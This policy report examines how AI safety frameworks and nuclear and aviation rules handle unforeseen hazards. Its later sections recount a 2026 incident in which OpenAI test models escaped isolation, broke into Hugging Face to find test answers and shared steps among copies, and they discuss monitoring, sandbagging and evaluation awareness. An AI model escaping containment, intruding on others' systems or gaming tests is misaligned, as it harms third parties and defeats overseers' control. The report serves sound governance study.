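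Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, offers some indirect support. He finds that AI companies' commitments are divided by type of hazard and lack explicit triggers for cases that involve more than one type, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A company whose testing teams follow the same divisions could easily have nobody free to work on a new hazard, though Mengesha doesn't claim that existing commitments crowd out such work.

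Before a release, the company can answer the objection by postponing the release, keeping the ten weeks and adding four for the third hazard. After a release this may be impossible, because customers are already using the model and the same few specialists must handle both kinds of hazard. A sensible exception would let the company move staff between hazards immediately if the total effort does not fall. It would have to tell the reviewer the same day, and move them back unless the reviewer agreed within, say, two weeks. The reviewer would also have to check that the company was not counting trivial work on the new hazard as a replacement for difficult work on the old ones.

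### Promises that don't name the hazard

Economists call a promise with no instructions for the third hazard an incomplete contract. A common explanation is that people cannot describe every contingency in advance. Halac and Yared observe in other work that even a country's fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every shock.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this explanation in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They showed that an inability to describe contingencies need not matter if the parties can foresee what the contingencies might be worth to them. For example, a buyer and a supplier may be unable to describe next year's product, but they can agree now on what each will receive for every possible combination of its cost and value. Once the product exists, they add its description to the contract. The contract includes a procedure that gives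 each party an incentive to report honestly.

The company's original table does not meet this condition. It did not include the third hazard, and its worst outcome was a loss of 80, not 500. A catch-all row would partly fix this, because the company could then write a promise about the size of a loss without naming its cause. It might promise to pause a release if any new hazard adds more than 2 to the expected loss. With a loss of 500, the third hazard would trigger the pause once δ exceeded 0.4%. The promise would cover a hazard that nobody could have described when the company made it, although the company would still have to estimate δ.

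Maskin and Tirole's argument is also most secure when the parties can commit not to renegotiate, but a voluntary safety policy has no other party who could refuse a change. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies and others would file plans for specified scenarios, including what would trigger action and what resources they would commit. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met, so breaking the promise would at least cost them money. But the registry would start from scenarios that somebody had thought of, so it would need an entry based on the size of the harm to cover anything else.

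Courts have ways of filling gaps, and *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) mentions two that economists have linked to unawareness. One is the doctrine that a court should interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If a company has promised to prevent "severe harm" and it is unclear whether the third hazard qualifies, a reviewer who followed this doctrine would decide that it does. The other is the force majeure clause, which excuses a party when extraordinary events prevent it from performing. That would be a bad model for AI safety promises, because a company could escape its obligations by calling a hazard unforeseeable, and that claim would be more convincing if the company had done little to look for hazards.

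Governments can also leave the gap open and prepare to fill it quickly. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend building up regulators' expertise and access to information now, and putting key definitions in rules that officials can update faster than a statute. They expect this to cost taxpayers some money and AI companies very little. These preparations would also help provide the independent reviewers that an escape clause requires. But companies could lobby regulators to loosen definitions that are quick to change, so regulators may need the same one-sided rule.

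### Liability for harm nobody expected

Liability law imposes obligations that do not depend on a list of hazards. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. In standard economic models, both rules lead companies to take the efficient amount of care. Negligence is more expensive to run because a court has to decide how much care was enough, yet it is the dominant rule in English and American law. Chakravarty and colleagues think unawareness may help explain why.

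In a simple version of their model, taking care x costs x² and reduces the expected harm by a fraction x. Suppose a court case reveals that a product can cause a harm of 10, and the parties learn that the probability is 10%. The expected harm without any care is 1, and the total cost, x² + (1 − x), is lowest when x is 0.5. Under a negligence rule, the court announces 0.5 as the standard of care. Other companies that know the size of the harm and the cost of care can then infer the 10% probability.

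Under strict liability, the court only orders the company to pay 10, so other companies learn that the harm can happen but not how likely it is. If one of them guesses 2%, it chooses a care level of 0.1, and the total cost is 0.91 instead of 0.75. Each company could investigate the probability itself, but they would all be paying for the same research. Chakravarty and colleagues therefore favor negligence.

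When a court announces a new standard, other companies learn of it even if the court excuses the company in the case. Chakravarty and colleagues note that their results would be the same if a court refused to apply a new standard retroactively. A court or regulator could therefore excuse a company that could not have known about a hazard and still tell everyone else what to do about it.

The real cases that Chakravarty and colleagues cite don't fit their model neatly. After a Pennsylvania jury found in 2016 that a gas company's fracking had been negligent, that company and 25 others launched a programme to reduce emissions. But the judge had ordered a new trial, and the parties settled before it took place. The National Football League also settled its case over players' brain injuries, as did the manufacturers of Agent Orange. These lawsuits may have made whole industries more careful, but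 because they ended in settlements, they are weak evidence that a court's standard caused the change. Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge that real standards of care can be much less precise than a number from which others could calculate a probability.

The model also assumes that the company can pay for any damage it causes. A company worth 100 that causes a loss of 500 cannot, so strict liability gives it too little reason to be careful. A negligence standard can still work if meeting it costs the company less than the damages it would otherwise risk. But a court normally sets the standard only after somebody has been harmed. An independent reviewer who published the reasons for each decision could inform other companies sooner.

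## Nuclear and aviation rules that are triggered by novelty itself

Reviewers can act before anyone is harmed if the law requires a review of every new kind of hazard. Two older US industries have such laws. A nuclear plant needs permission for a change that could cause a new type of accident, and aviation regulators write extra rules for an aircraft with a novel feature. Each law contains a novelty trigger, a clause that requires a review whenever a hazard is of a new type, regardless of its estimated size.

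### Eight reasons for a nuclear plant to ask first

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants. Each plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment, what that equipment has to do, and the calculations showing that it will. A regulation known as 50.59, listed as *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the federal government's online code (eCFR), lets the owner change the equipment or procedures, or run an experiment, without asking the NRC. The owner must ask first if the licence's technical specifications would have to change, or if the plan meets any of eight criteria.

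| | The owner needs permission if the change would |
|---|---|
| 1 | make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent |
| 2 | make a malfunction of safety equipment in the report more than minimally more likely |
| 3 | make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse |
| 4 | make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse |
| 5 | create the possibility of an accident of a different type than any in the report |
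| 6 | create the possibility of a malfunction of safety equipment with a different result than any in the report |
| 7 | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
| 8 | depart from a method of evaluation that the report relies on |

The first four criteria allow small increases without permission. As worded, the fifth requires the owner to get permission for any change that could cause a new type of accident, however improbable. Someone still has to decide which possibilities are too far-fetched to count.

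The NRC's rules do not apply to AI, and the comparisons with AI in this section are this report's own. But suppose the company in the running example had to follow those rules and wanted to let its model operate the user's computer. A rise in the probability of misuse from 7% to 7.01% would probably count as minimal. The third hazard would require permission at any δ, even one far below the 0.6% at which releasing stops being worthwhile.

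Once the owner has analysed a new type of accident and the NRC has approved the change, the analysis counts as part of the safety report, and that type of accident is no longer new. Organisations add new hazards to a risk register in much the same way.

The rule dates from 1962. Until 1999, according to the Federal Register (1999), a plant needed permission for any "unreviewed safety question". That included any possible increase in the probability or consequences of a known accident, as well as any new type of accident or malfunction. The 1999 revision allowed minimal increases for known hazards but still required permission for new types of accident.

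### What counts as different

The regulation defines a "change" and an "experiment" but not a "type" of accident, so it isn't obvious whether an old accident with a new cause counts as a new type. For malfunctions, the NRC now looks at the result. In 1998 its staff proposed that owners should not need permission for a new type of malfunction if its result had already been evaluated for the plant (NRC, 1999).

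For example, suppose that after a software upgrade, a pump that used to fail only through wear can also fail through a coding error. If the error only makes the pump stop, the result is the same as before. But the error could stop several pumps running the same software at once, which is a new result if the safety report covers the loss of only one.

An AI company could use the same test. A model might delete a customer's data because it misread an instruction, or because a malicious web page contained instructions to delete it. The result is the same, so reviewers would not have to examine every new cause. But skipping that review is safe only if the old safeguard also works against the new cause. For example, asking customers to word their instructions more carefully would not prevent deletions caused by a malicious web page.

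As with the incident log, a company could define its categories so broadly that nothing counted as new. The owner of a nuclear plant can't do this as easily, because the safety report describes particular accidents in detail before anyone proposes the change.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the plant owners' trade association, wrote more detailed guidance for them called NEI 96-07. Pietrangelo (2000), then its director of licensing, revised a draft in response to the NRC's comments and sent it to the agency to endorse. A later version has about three pages on accidents of a different type and about 20 on malfunctions with a different result (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2020). The NRC endorsed the original guidance but later had to clarify statements that could have misled owners about changing methods of evaluation. AI companies would probably also have to write much of the first guidance themselves,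 because they know their systems best, and a regulator would need enough expertise to correct it.

### The owner decides first

The plant's owner initially decides whether a change meets any of the criteria. If it doesn't, the owner must keep a written evaluation explaining why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If it does, the owner applies for a licence amendment and cannot make the change until the NRC issues one. The NRC gives public notice and consults the state before deciding.

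Many changes never reach a full evaluation, because the guidance lets owners first screen out those that have no adverse effect on the plant's safety functions. The NRC argues that only an adverse change could meet the criteria, so evaluating the others would always lead to the same answer. Its inspectors can review changes that owners have screened out.

That defence works only if the person doing the screening recognises an adverse effect. An engineer who has never thought of a hazard will see nothing adverse in a change that creates it, and will screen the change out in good faith. The novelty trigger therefore catches a hazard missing from the safety report only if somebody at the plant has thought of it.

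Subliminal learning shows how this could happen in AI. Until Cloud and colleagues published their results, a developer planning to train one model on number sequences from another would have had no reason to suspect a new type of accident, but now the developer would have to consider one. A novelty trigger can make every company take account of a hazard only after someone has discovered it.

A second group of experts may notice what the owner missed. In the United States, the law provides for an independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC on reactor hazards. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a new rule will focus the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. This gives the committee more time for cases where there is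 the least experience. But someone has to recognise a design as novel before the committee looks at it, so a design that looks familiar but has an unfamiliar hazard could go to fewer reviewers than before.

### Known accidents get a number

The NRC's current proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that an increase is minimal under criteria 1 and 2. This model estimates how often different sequences of failures would damage the reactor core or cause a large early release of radioactivity. It would have to cover the entire proposed change, and the plant would still have to keep its safety margins and layers of independent protection. The criteria on new types of accident and new results would not change.

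There is a good reason to treat them differently, though the proposal does not give it. A risk assessment adds up the frequencies of the accident sequences in its model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a change reduces that total from 10 to 8 per million years of operation but creates a new sequence that the model leaves out, with a frequency of 5. The assessment would show an improvement, although the true total had risen to 13. A separate question about new types of accident gives someone a chance to notice the missing sequence.

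The proposal would also relax criterion 8, which covers the methods owners use to estimate risk. At present, an owner can alter part of a method only if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, and can switch methods only if the NRC has approved the new one for that purpose. Without this criterion, an owner could make a change look safe by calculating its effects more favourably. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that comparing results from different methods was not valid, and that owners should use the same method to analyse the plant before and after a change.

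AI companies can also make a model look safer by changing the test. But using the same test for two models does not always make the comparison fair. If the newer model is better at detecting when it is being tested, it may score better for that reason alone.

The NRC argues that the current restriction discourages owners from adopting more accurate methods. Under the proposal, once the NRC had approved an owner's procedure for checking that a method is reliable, the owner could change methods without asking each time. Approving the procedure may suit AI better than approving individual tests, since tests go out of date quickly. But it would also give AI companies more influence over their own results, so the regulator would need to check some of those results independently.

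None of this is law yet. The public comment period closed on August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). As of September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 26, 2027 as the date for the final rule.

### When the plant stays the same

The 50.59 rule applies when a plant's owner wants to change something. If scientists discover a new hazard in a plant that is running as its licence describes, there is no change to review. The NRC then has to order the owner to make a change, which it calls backfitting, and the NRC carries the burden of proof.

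Under eCFR's *Backfitting*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally has to show that a new requirement would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant during the work. The NRC says in its guidelines that it expects to make such changes, but formal review keeps them orderly and predictable. Owners have spent large sums relying on the old requirements.

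In the release example, suppose the company discovers the third hazard after it has released the model. The regulator wants a safeguard that would remove the hazard completely, at a cost of 1. With a loss of 500, the benefit is 500δ, so the cost is justified only if δ is above 0.2%. A novelty trigger would have forced a review before the release without an estimate of δ, but the regulator now needs that estimate to justify the safeguard, and δ is the hardest number to estimate.

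Under the backfit rule, the NRC doesn't need to justify the cost of a change that is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or one that redefines what protection is adequate. In those cases the NRC must require the change, and cost can affect only how the owner carries it out. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it left the role of cost unclear. If the danger is immediate, the NRC can act first and document its reasons afterwards.

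A newly discovered hazard could fall under either exception. But the rule sets no fixed number for "adequate", which gives the regulator considerable discretion and gives an owner who disagrees grounds to dispute the decision. The alternative would be to wait for a reliable δ after every discovery.

Chatbot psychosis would have fallen under backfitting, because the chatbots were already in use when Østergaard published his editorial. Without verified cases, a regulator could hardly have shown that a costly redesign would substantially increase protection. The regulator might have been able to justify adding a test, which would have cost much less and produced some of the missing evidence.

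The NRC may also change how it sets new requirements for existing plants, an update that *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists among the proposals the agency published in September. The executive order behind the NRC's reforms also calls for "stringent thresholds" before the agency can demand design changes once construction is under way. Such thresholds protect builders from expensive late demands, but they make it harder to respond to a hazard discovered late.

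### The Boeing 787's batteries

Aviation law goes beyond requiring permission by making the regulator fill gaps in its own rules before it certifies a novel aircraft. Under 14 CFR 21.16, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes "special conditions" for a design when a novel or unusual feature makes the existing safety standards inadequate. These conditions must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary standards. To know whether they are strict enough, the FAA has to know how the new feature might fail.

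In 2007, the FAA issued special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. On January 7, 2013, a cleaner noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston. *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reports that a mechanic found heavy smoke and two flames coming from the battery of the auxiliary power unit, which supplies electricity when the main engines are off. Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner* reports that the mechanic's fire extinguisher did not put the fire out. All 183 passengers and 11 crew had already left the aircraft. Later that month, a battery failed on a second 787 in Japan, and regulators grounded the fleet.

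The NTSB adopted its final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), almost two years after the Boston fire. FlightGlobal quotes the report's conclusion that an internal short circuit in one cell led to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself uncontrollably, and that the runaway spread to the neighbouring cells. Boeing had not included design requirements to limit the most severe effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA failed to notice this when it certified the aircraft.

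The novelty trigger had worked, since the FAA had recognised that the batteries were new and written rules specifically for them. But the analysis that followed failed because neither Boeing nor the FAA properly allowed for how far a fault in one cell could spread, so a broader definition of "novel" would not have helped.

An AI review could make the same mistake. Suppose reviewers estimate a 1% chance that one copy of a model develops a fault, and a loss of 5 if it does, because they assume the fault would stay in that copy. The expected value of releasing the model is then 0.99 × 3.1 − 0.05, or about +3.0. But if the copies exchange messages and the fault spreads to 100 of them, the loss is 500 and the expected value is 0.99 × 3.1 − 5, or about −1.9. The reviewers would have identified the fault and estimated its probability correctly, but approved a release that the company should have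 held back.

The 787 shows that special conditions can fail, but one case can't show how often they do. When they prevent a fire, there is no accident for the NTSB to investigate. The 787's batteries might also have been more dangerous without the special conditions.

The NTSB's criticism suggests that regulators can rely less on a complete analysis if the damage from a fault is limited, whatever its cause. Battery failures continued after the grounding. In January 2014 a technician at Tokyo's Narita airport saw white smoke coming from under another Japan Airlines 787, in what the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) calls a "battery event". Engineers who cannot rule out another failure can still try to stop it from spreading. Similarly, an AI company could restrict what copies of a model can send to one another before it knows every way that one of them might go wrong.

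### What an AI regulator would need

An AI law could easily copy the words "an accident of a different type than any previously evaluated", but they would have little effect without a document recording which accidents the company had evaluated. That document would need a list of risks, which EU and Californian law both have procedures for extending. To match a nuclear safety report, it would also have to describe the tools the model can use, who can use the model, the safeguards, and the tests showing that the safeguards work. It would have to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a proposed change went beyond what it covers.

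The law would also have to define what counts as a change. Giving a model access to a new tool or a new group of users is similar to altering part of a reactor, since much of the old analysis may still apply. Training a new model is different because it can change all of the model's behaviour at once. The NRC's July proposal would reserve a simpler system of quality checks for reactors that closely follow a design already built and operated. By that standard, most new frontier models would be the first of their kind and would need a full review rather than a comparison with the previous model.

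The definition should cover internal experiments as well as releases, because a company can do harm with an unreleased model if it gives the model access to outside systems during testing. The nuclear rule already covers any test that uses equipment outside the limits in the safety report.

The regulator would need the power to refuse a change, as the NRC has. It would also need staff who could challenge the company's judgement that nothing was new, including by checking some of the changes the company had screened out.

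AI companies change their products much more often than nuclear plants change their pumps, so a regulator that had to approve every update would either delay useful improvements or stop reading the applications carefully. Letting companies screen out minor changes would keep the number of applications manageable, but the regulator would miss some hazards that the companies had not thought of.

Even with all this in place, reviewers will sometimes agree that a hazard is new but have no idea how likely or severe it is. The law should say what happens then. Otherwise, the company and its critics will argue over whether to approve a model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous. Grant and Quiggin's test offers a reasonable default, which is to approve a release only if it has a fallback that limits the loss. The company could apply for a wider release once it knew enough about the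 hazard to add it to the safety document.

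## OpenAI's framework and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's own rules for dangerous models, called the Preparedness Framework, share some parts with a nuclear plant's safety report. The framework lists the capabilities that worry the company, thresholds for each, and the safeguards required when a model reaches one. OpenAI published it in 2023, revised it in 2025, and announced another revision in August 2026, a month after its own models broke into another company's systems during a safety test.

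### The 2023 search for unknown hazards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to rate each model from low to critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. After safeguards were added, it would release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below.

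OpenAI wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team would watch for new categories of catastrophic risk and argue for adding them. The team would report every month to the company's leaders, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. Anyone proposing a change to the framework had to supply the new wording and the evidence for and against the change. The advisory group would assess the proposal, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could overrule them. If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a faster process.

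OpenAI had therefore given its catch-all category an owner and a schedule. It also included the category in a sample scorecard, which it described as purely illustrative. The scorecard rated "Unknown Unknowns" as low both before and after safeguards. OpenAI gave examples of tests that could support a rating for the four named categories, but none for unknown risks. It is hard to see what could justify a "low" rating for unknown risks, except perhaps a record of how earlier surprises had turned out.

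### Five tests for a place on the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides capabilities into two groups. One group, the Tracked Categories, consists of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High threshold, for models that make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous. Most of OpenAI's promises depend on this threshold. A model that reaches it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could open a new route to severe harm with no real precedent, so it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

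The Research Categories have no thresholds. They cover long-range autonomy, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to work out how each could cause harm, develop ways to measure the capabilities involved, and publish summaries where feasible.

In this revision, OpenAI refined "model autonomy" by splitting it into three parts. It tracked self-improvement and moved the other two to research. It also removed persuasion, which did not meet its new criteria. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse.

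To become a Tracked Category, a risk must pass five tests:

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how the capability would cause severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | There is a plausible scenario in which the harm is severe by OpenAI's definition |
| Net new | People could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
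| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following |

A good argument for requiring a risk to be measurable is that outsiders cannot check whether a company has respected a threshold that nobody can test for. But a newly conceived hazard usually will not be measurable at first, because nobody has had a reason to build an evaluation for it.

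Suppose the company in the running example gives the third hazard a δ of 1%, needs six months to develop a test, and has three models ready for release in the meantime. The expected value of releasing each one is 3.1 − 5.03, or about −1.9, so it should hold them all back. If its only rule is a framework like OpenAI's, the hazard is still in a research category and no threshold stops any of the releases. If the company releases all three and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes the loss of 500 is about 3%.

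Once OpenAI tracks a category of hazard, doubt about a model's ability in that category leads to more caution. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 about its legal obligations, says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Doubt about how to measure a new hazard leads to less caution, because it keeps the hazard out of the tracked categories.

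The research categories do have some effect. If a model reaches High in any tracked category, one potential response OpenAI lists for long-range autonomy is a report on safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. For underperformance on tests, OpenAI suggests assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. But a model that is dangerous only in some new way might reach no tracked threshold. A company could cover that case by immediately tracking any new hazard that is plausible and severe, and allowing only releases with a fallback until it has a test for that hazard. This would extend Grant and Quiggin's rule, and OpenAI does not propose it.

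The 2025 version no longer has a process for finding unknown unknowns, a monthly report or a team assigned to the search, as the 2023 version did. OpenAI replaced them with a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside experts. It reviews the tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and the whole framework at least once a year. OpenAI kept the fast track. Its list of 12 key changes includes the lower priority given to safety drills, but not the removal of the search. A holistic assessment might still find new hazards, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has missed a deadline for looking.

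### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the tests on isolated computers and left off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. The models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented".

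According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company had never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the run because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

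OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw a model reaching the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other copies of itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff on call decided the test could continue. When the same activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not realise the models had been communicating or what that might mean.

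The tests and earlier training had encouraged this behaviour. During training, models had sometimes earned rewards for getting answers in ways OpenAI did not intend. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another. Some copies recognised that they were going beyond their task and stopped, but others carried on.

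### An old hazard in an unexpected place

OpenAI does not say which of the four kinds of unforeseen hazard this was, but its documents contain enough information to classify it. In 2023, OpenAI warned that a model with critical hacking ability could be used against its infrastructure. It also wanted reliable evidence that such a model would not begin an attack without instructions. In 2025, it wrote that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. The May 2026 document listed "loss of control" as a risk, which included a model evading its developer's controls. OpenAI described most of its levels for that risk as exploratory.

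The hazard was therefore on OpenAI's lists, but without a published probability. Pachocki's explanation suggests that people at the company had an estimate in mind and that it was too low. "Unprecedented" may be a fair description of the event, which Hugging Face's chief executive also thought was possibly the first of its kind, but OpenAI had already imagined this kind of hazard.

In Karni and Vierø's theory, a link between a familiar act and a familiar harm is new only if the person had given it a probability of zero. OpenAI had given a small probability to the link between testing a model and a break-in. It had isolated the tests, which would have made little sense if it had been certain that they could not harm anyone outside. So although the link came as a surprise, it was not new in this sense, and OpenAI could have raised its probability by ordinary conditionalisation after the warnings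 in May.

The link was much less visible in OpenAI's rules. The 2025 framework applied mainly to deployments, though OpenAI could also examine a model during development if it thought the model might already pose a severe risk. The framework also instructed evaluators to test a version of the model that almost never refused dangerous requests. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it makes the test more dangerous. The framework described safeguards for releases, large-scale internal use and the development of Critical models, but none specifically for the tests.

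A better release rule would not have helped either, because a company tests a model before deciding whether to release it, and by then it has already taken the risk of a breakout. The running example leaves out that risk, since it values holding a model back at zero on the grounds that nothing can go wrong. The company in the example needs to decide separately whether and how to run each test.

The most plausibly new part of the incident is that models working on separate tasks shared what they had found. While investigating, OpenAI discovered that this had also happened, rarely, during training. Accounting for sharing is a refinement, because it splits "a model escapes" into escaping alone and escaping with help, but it can enormously change the estimated probability of escape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that escaping takes three steps and each copy of a model has an independent 10%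 chance of working out each one. A copy working alone succeeds with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Among 100 copies that cannot communicate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If they share every step they work out, the group fails only if all 100 copies miss the same step, so it succeeds about 99.99% of the time.

Under the test proposed earlier for reopening estimates, OpenAI should recheck any figure that relied on copies of a model working alone. It should also recheck hacking scores from runs in which models could look up the answers, since those scores measured cheating as well as skill. It would not need to recheck a trial that measured how much a model helped human novices in a laboratory.

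### Pauses, restarts and a Critical model

OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, when its security monitoring flagged unusual activity, and it restricted access to the research model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then suspended the use of its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet, and reviewed each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

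A second problem became public on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had made the first condition easier to meet in 2025, because the 2023 version of the framework had set it at "all software projects". Under the older wording, OpenAI might have waited longer to act.

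The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, and monitored the rest. This may have been reasonable, but the framework described only the High standard in detail, so OpenAI had to work out the Critical standard when it already had a model that might need it. The length of the halt depended on how quickly it did so.

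The capability threshold nevertheless worked much as Karnofsky intended. OpenAI had described the ability in advance, tested for it, and tightened its security before anyone reported harm from Astra. The breach did not cross any such threshold, and OpenAI acted on it only after its models had damaged another company's security.

It is less clear which event caused the two-week pause. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had added urgency. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as coming after the incident, to make the training systems more secure. If OpenAI paused mainly because of Astra, the pause is evidence that a promise made in advance can stop work, but if it paused mainly because of the breach, the pause was improvised. The suspensions in July, at least,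 came before OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical.

On August 18, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It required monitoring for Astra whenever the model used tools.

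The new system checks every token, or piece of text, that a model produces and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. In June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they don't have to recognise the hazard or estimate its probability before pausing. But the monitors look for particular kinds of behaviour, such as unauthorised access and data theft, so they could still miss a hazard that involved none of them.

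OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. If a series of tests costs 1 unit in the running example, monitoring adds 0.2. With a loss of 50 from a breakout, monitoring is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one by more than 0.4 percentage points.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was training future versions of Astra, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the same statement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, with tighter limits on the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

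Part of the evidence came from a test that OpenAI had based on the breach. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI had no such test in July, and it could measure the hazard within weeks only because an accident had shown it what to test for.

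The result for Astra is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI does not say in its statement how many tests there were. If there were 100, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested.

Both the restart and the release decision loosened restrictions that OpenAI had imposed a few weeks earlier. Its framework let the company's leaders and board make both decisions without any outsider's agreement. OpenAI did bring in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour in July, and they published their own report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This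 should give outsiders much better information, but an escape clause of the kind described earlier also needs a reviewer who can refuse approval.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for each stage of a model's life (research, internal use and public release), including the stage at which the breach happened. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools, because the breach showed that isolation alone could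 not contain highly capable models.

### The missing rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI judged it under the 2025 text. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. The November policy fills some of the gap, but it is a separate document.

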